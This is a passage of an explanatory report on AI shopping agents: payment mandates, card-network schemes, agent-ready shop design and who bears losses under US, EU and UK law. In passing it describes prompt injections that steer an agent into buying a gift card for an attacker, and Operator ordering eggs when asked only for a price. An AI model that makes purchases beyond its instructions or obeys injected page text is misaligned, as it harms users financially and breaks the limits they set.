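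These checks protect the user if the agent changes the order after approval, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection. They also protect the merchant by providing proof that the user approved this order. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the important checks have to run in ordinary code. But when the user is there to approve the final order, an ordinary checkout often works just as well, according to AP2's documentation.

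Mandates are more useful when the user is away. The user signs "open" mandates that set conditions for a future purchase, such as the acceptable price. These include the agent's public key so that another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check both signatures and whether the order meets each condition.

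One safeguard still depends partly on the agent, which must not use an open mandate for a second order unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. This rule would stop an agent from booking two rooms with one mandate, but only if the agent obeys it or a payment company notices the second attempt.

### What a signature can't prove

A signature proves which order or conditions the user approved, but not that they matched what the user had asked for. The agent works out what the user wants before writing the contents of the mandates, and AP2 leaves that interpretation to the agent's developer.

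Suppose the person going to Lisbon asks the agent to book a room while they sleep. The agent prepares an open mandate for a hotel in Lisbon for two nights from 14 May, costing at most €300 in total, but leaves out the requirement for free cancellation. The person signs it without noticing. The agent then books the non-refundable room for €256. The booking is wrong even though both signatures are valid, the hash matches and the order meets every condition in the mandate.

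Software can also check only the conditions it is programmed to evaluate. AP2 requires each type of condition to have a defined format and a test. This works for a price limit or a list of acceptable sellers, but "a quiet room" would be much harder to define. The person could approve the final booking instead, but in the experiments described earlier, people often missed errors even when an agent asked them to check.

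The merchant's signature fixes the terms of the offer, so it provides the proof that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found missing. It has a similar limit, though, because a fake shop can also sign an order without having anything to sell.

### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks have built their own schemes. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which approved agents sign their requests to merchants' websites.

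Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* sets out three levels of tests for merchants. The first level requires little new technology: agents should be able to find products, read the returns policy and complete the ordinary checkout without pop-ups covering the purchase buttons. At the second level, the merchant checks the agent's signed identity and its payment credential. The merchant verifies the credential's signature, its hash and a one-time number that helps prevent anyone from reusing a copy.

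The third level is closest to AP2. The merchant offers functions for agents, records the limits of what the buyer intends to purchase, and tests that it rejects requests outside those limits. Merchants that take part in Agent Pay, Mastercard's payment scheme for agents, also check a chain of three credentials called Verifiable Intent. Like AP2's checks, these can let a wrong purchase through if the agent recorded the buyer's intent incorrectly.

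### A clearer shop without new functions

A shop can also help agents by making its ordinary pages easier to read. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, July 2026) compared two versions of a prototype shop with the same products, prices and stock. The agent-ready version had more descriptive labels on its controls and provided its product data in a format that software can read directly. It also added evidence for product claims, dates showing whether information was current, and clearer descriptions of what each product was for. It didn't offer functions like Shopify's.

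Three models, all using the Browser Use harness, attempted each of five tasks ten times on each version, for 150 runs per version.

| Result | Ordinary shop | Agent-ready shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 74 (49.3%) | 134 (89.3%) |
| Partial success | 43 | 3 |
| Failure | 33 | 13 |
| Average steps | 9.31 | 6.49 |

Most of the improvement came from turning partial successes into full ones. On the ordinary shop, agents often found the right product or page but missed some details. Full success rose from 23% to 100% on a task to extract product details and from 17% to 93% on a task to compare products.

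The agent-ready shop helped much less with judgement. Of the 16 runs that still fell short, 7 were on a task that required choosing a product under several constraints, and 6 were on a question about store policy. The improvements on these two tasks could be due to chance. The remaining errors included choosing the wrong product, overlooking a constraint and drawing the wrong conclusion from available information.

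The 40-point gain is probably larger than a real shop would get. The researchers tested one prototype with only five tasks, and repeating a task ten times with the same model provides less evidence than testing ten different tasks. They also made all the changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from the extra information. The models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, were already old, and newer ones might have done better on the ordinary shop.

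### The retreat from buying inside a chat

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, the first large test of a checkout built for agents. It used ACP to let people pay without leaving ChatGPT, starting with Etsy sellers. In March 2026, OpenAI and Shopify changed their plans for Shopify's merchants. Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 that buyers would still find products in ChatGPT but would pay in the merchant's own store, either in a browser inside the ChatGPT app or in a separate tab.

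Modern Retail attributed the change to companies still experimenting with the role of shopping in AI assistants, and said it was unclear how many people were comfortable buying inside a chat. This is consistent with the Comet data, in which people asked agents to search far more often than to buy. Merchants may also have preferred the new arrangement. Shopify argues that when an agent works on the merchant's own site, the merchant keeps its branding and customer relationship.

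Shopify said that shoppers often dropped out at checkout when its earlier shopping service sent them to a merchant's site to pay, according to EconoTimes. Shop MCP and the WebMCP checkout are partly attempts to fix this. They keep the purchase in the merchant's store but let the agent do most of the work there.

Shopify's merchants joined WebMCP without having to do anything, which gave it wide coverage almost immediately. But WebMCP works only in browsers built on Chromium, the software behind Chrome, and McSaveney found that few of the agents that could use it had reached shoppers in New Zealand by October. Shopify also partnered with Meta to let Muse pay through Shop Pay in all Shopify stores, just as Amazon was blocking Muse.

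A merchant's own defences can also block agents. Walmart, a Muse partner, wants their orders, but its website was blocking agents with a test that checks whether visitors are human. Walmart said this was unintentional, according to a TechCrunch report that McSaveney cites.

### Functions or browsing

Functions are more dependable than clicking through pages, but they work only in shops that offer them. A browsing agent can try any site that lets it in. Suppose 40% of a person's errands involve shops with functions, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time, and it succeeds 70% of the time when it browses:

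| Method | Successful errands out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Functions only | 38 |
| Browsing only | 70 |
| Functions where available, browsing elsewhere | 80 |

Agents do best when they combine a page's functions with ordinary browsing, and some products already do this. ChatGPT may fall back on ordinary browsing when a page has no suitable function, according to Search Engine Journal.

Using functions alone could also raise the price a person pays. In the earlier example of Lisbon room prices, the cheapest of ten rooms costs about €209 on average. If only two of the ten hotels accept bookings through functions, an agent limited to those two would pay about €233. The agent would do better to search all ten hotels and use functions only to book, if the chosen hotel offers them.

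Functions will probably help most with ordinary retail, where buying any of millions of products takes the same few steps. UCP's hotel functions could eventually make the Lisbon booking more reliable, but each hotel or booking site must adopt them first. A small dental practice has less reason to build functions for agents, so its patients' agents will probably have to keep using its website.

An agent that switches from checkout functions to the page partway through an order can create a duplicate order, for example by clicking "Pay" after `complete_checkout` returns an error. Shopify tells agents not to work around its functions by operating the page themselves. If the checkout functions are missing, the agent should leave the rest of the purchase to the shopper.

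## Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

If an agent books a non-refundable room in Lisbon for €256 when the user asked for free cancellation, the user will usually bear the loss, because the hotel has a valid booking and the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised. The user may have a claim against the company that provides the agent, but the outcome is uncertain. Who bears the loss may also change if the user's instruction was vague, the hotel's page was misleading or an attacker steered the agent.

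According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by AI agents, so older rules on contracts, payments and returns apply. Chargeflow sells services that help merchants contest disputed payments.

### Why the user is usually bound

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute on electronic contracts. Section 14, as published in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two parties' software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what the software did or the terms it accepted. A user therefore can't get out of a booking just because only the agent read the hotel's terms.

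Section 14 removes that objection, but it doesn't prove that a particular user agreed to a particular order. A court would probably look at what the user did, such as giving the agent the task and a card. The hotel sees only a completed form with the guest's name on it. If private instructions in a chat could undo an order, shops couldn't rely on the orders they receive.

Under the West Virginia Legislature's version of Section 10, *Effect of change or error*, a person can undo an error they made while dealing with a shop's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. Someone who typed 11 instead of 1 on a page with no review step could use this rule.

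The rule is less useful to someone whose agent made the mistake. It covers errors by the individual, and a court might not count the agent's error as the user's own. Most checkouts also show a summary before the final button, which is a chance to correct the order even if only the agent saw it.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations template for national laws, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A hotel that receives an order for 50 rooms from one guest might have to ask whether it is a mistake, but it would not have to ask about an order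 for one non-refundable room. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

The law is less certain in the EU. A consumer there must explicitly acknowledge that an order creates an obligation to pay, and Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds it unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. If a court decided that it can't, the consumer might not be bound by the order. That would be hard on shops, which often can't tell an agent from a person.

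### Whether the payment was authorised

A user who is bound by the contract may still ask the bank to reverse the payment. In the United States, Regulation E (for debit cards and bank transfers) and Regulation Z (for credit cards) limit what a consumer loses to unauthorised payments. The limit for a credit card is $50. For a debit card, it is $50 if the consumer reports the loss within two business days and up to $500 after that. If the consumer misses a 60-day deadline, there is no limit on losses from later payments. If an agent spends $300 from a bank account and the user reports it the next day, the user loses at most $50 if the payment was unauthorised and the full $300 if it was authorised.

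Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives a card to a relative is liable for whatever the relative spends, even beyond the agreed limit, until the consumer tells the bank the permission has ended. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents: a user who hands over payment credentials has presumably authorised the payment, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. Chargeflow and the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents banks, consider this less settled. The rule was written for people, and US regulators have not said whether it also covers handing credentials to software.

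Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. This seems unlikely to help when an agent buys the wrong thing, because the bank still sent the right amount to the right merchant.

A credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This test could be difficult to apply to Operator's egg order. Fowler had asked only for a price, so Operator had no actual authority to buy, but its access to a saved card could have made the order look authorised to the shop. If Fowler kept the eggs, the card issuer could also argue that Fowler had benefited, which counts against calling a payment unauthorised.

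Credit card users can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, according to Goodwin. This helps if the hotel cancels the room or provides a worse one, but the user has a weak case if the hotel provides exactly what the agent booked.

The card networks have started to write their own rules. The 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Chargeflow reports. The provider must get the cardholder's consent, follow only the criteria the cardholder has set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa has not added a separate procedure for disputes about agents. Mastercard's published principles for agent payments don't cover liability.

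FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* predicts that private rules like these will shape disputes long before courts settle the law. But Visa describes its rules as governing the financial institutions in its system, and private rules can't remove consumers' statutory rights. Such rules may also not apply when an agent types an ordinary saved card number into a checkout page.

Good records could settle many of these disputes. As TinyFish notes, an order confirmation shows what the agent bought, but not what the user asked for or why the agent chose that option. Users therefore have reason to keep the original request as well as the receipt.

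### Returns and cancellation

The most dependable remedy is a right to cancel regardless of who made the mistake. In the EU, a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, as BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. For goods, the period runs from delivery, so the buyer can see the mistake before the deadline. EU law also requires a button for withdrawing online, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

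The EU right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover most of the bookings people would delegate to an agent. The Consumer Rights Directive excludes hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure services for specific dates, as well as goods made to order, and passenger transport is largely outside its rules. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so buyers usually depend on the shop's own policy.

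The exclusion protects sellers whose product expires. A shop can resell a returned jumper, but a hotel can't resell a night that has passed. If an agent orders the wrong €60 jumper and return postage costs €6, the user loses €6 and some time. If it books the wrong room, the user loses €256. The user may also discover a booking error too late to cancel.

A refundable rate gives the user a contractual right to cancel for a refund, which the law doesn't provide. For the Lisbon room, it costs €34 more. As protection against the agent's mistakes alone, it is worth the extra money only if the agent has more than a 13% chance of making an error that would waste the €256, and the user notices the error by 11 May. But the refundable rate also covers illness and changes of plan, which may be reason enough to pay for it.

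### Claims against the agent company

Google holds the user responsible for auto browse's mistakes. The 2025 version of OpenAI's terms for US customers capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone on a $20-a-month plan could therefore recover no more than $240, and would have to show that OpenAI was legally at fault. Consumer law can override some such terms, especially in the EU.

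A product's safeguards can also affect a later claim. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers on 13 November 2026, requires the user to approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID, according to Chargeflow. This should prevent purchases the user did not approve, such as the egg order. But the check also makes it harder for users to argue that they did not authorise a payment, even if they overlooked the refund terms.

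### Four kinds of mistake

The table shows what a user could probably recover under these rules, mainly in the United States. Attacks have two rows because recovery depends on how the attacker got the money.

| What went wrong | From the merchant | From the card issuer | From the agent company | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a clear instruction | Only ordinary returns or cancellation | Probably nothing | Possibly something, within its terms | Fairly certain for the merchant, uncertain for the agent company |
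| The instruction was vague | Only ordinary returns or cancellation | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Fairly certain |
| The page was misleading | A refund, with proof of what the page showed | Possibly a refund on a credit card | Probably nothing | Fairly certain if the page would mislead a person |
| An attacker stole the card details | Usually nothing | All but $50 on a credit card | Possibly something | Fairly certain |
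| An attacker made the agent buy something | Only ordinary returns or cancellation | Unclear | Possibly something | Uncertain |

The user has the strongest case against the agent company when the agent misreads a clear instruction, because the request and the booking plainly differ. The case is weaker if the user approved a summary that showed the refund terms. If the user asked only for "a room in Lisbon" and dislikes the one the agent chose, neither the hotel nor the agent company has clearly done anything wrong.

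If the hotel offered free cancellation on its page and later refused it, the user can hold the hotel to that offer. A screenshot from the trajectory may be the only proof. EU law also entitles consumers to a refund of extras sold through pre-ticked boxes, such as the €9 travel insurance in the earlier example. A fake hotel is unlikely to refund anyone, so the user's only realistic chance of getting the money back is through the card issuer.

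The law is less clear when a page misleads an agent but would not mislead a person. Busch notes that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but has no equivalent protection for their agents. A hotel could argue that a human visitor would have understood the page. The user could reply that the hotel knew agents used the page, but no settled rule makes the hotel liable on that basis.

If an attacker tricks the agent into revealing card details and then uses them, the payment is a familiar kind of fraud. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat bank transfers made with stolen login details as unauthorised. But a prompt injection might instead make the agent buy a gift card from an honest shop and send the code to the attacker. The user never agreed to that purchase and gained nothing from it, which supports a refund. However, the user had given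 the agent the card, and under Goodwin's reading that could be enough to make the payment authorised.

### What regulators have proposed

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, contains the most specific rules for shopping agents. Article 26 would require an agent's provider to let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, or none, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). If the provider received a commission or had another conflict of interest, it would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm any contracts. Consumers would not waive any of their rights by using an agent.

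These rules could prevent some bad purchases, but they don't settle who pays for a mistake by an agent with no conflict of interest. Chargeflow notes that the proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law. Its general ban on deceptive design refers to interfaces that deceive or manipulate "consumers", so it may still not cover pages that mislead only agents. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles.

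In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible if an agent it uses to deal with customers does something illegal. Ashurst's *Free agent?* puts the maximum fine at 10% of global turnover. The CMA's guidance would apply if a shop's own assistant misled a customer about refunds, but it isn't aimed at mistakes by a shopper's agent. The Treasury has asked whether the rules on consent and liability for payments need to change for agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October, and it had published no response by mid-November.

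US regulators have done less. In November, Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, argued that it was too early for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming, But Regulation Meant for Humans Will Slow It* (2026) criticises the lack of action, because Regulation E does not clearly cover cases where an agent orders the wrong item or quantity.

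### Who should bear the loss

The main argument for making agent companies pay is that they can prevent the most errors, because they can correct a fault for every user at once, rather than checking one booking as a user would. A company that pays for mistakes also has more reason to fix them. It can also spread the cost across all bookings. If one booking in 100 leads to a €256 loss, covering every loss would add €2.56 to the cost of each booking, which most users would probably prefer to a small chance of losing €256. Busch argues that without clear liability, consumers have little reason to trust agents and providers have little incentive to offer them.

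The argument for making users bear the losses is that they write the instructions and decide how much freedom to give the agent. They also know things the agent doesn't, such as whether they can travel on a Friday afternoon. If companies paid for every unwanted purchase, some users would change their minds and then claim the agent had made a mistake. If these false claims were as common as genuine ones, the cost would double to €5.12 a booking. Companies might respond by asking users to approve every step or by refusing to let agents pay.

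Dividing losses according to the user's instructions would address many of these objections. The agent company would pay when its agent broke a condition the user had clearly stated, and the user would bear losses from choices they left open. In the Lisbon example, the company would cover the cost of the non-refundable room but not of a room with the wrong kind of bed. A complete signed mandate could be evidence of the user's conditions. The case for making the company pay is even stronger for prompt injections, because a user can't guard against hidden text on a page that only the agent has read.
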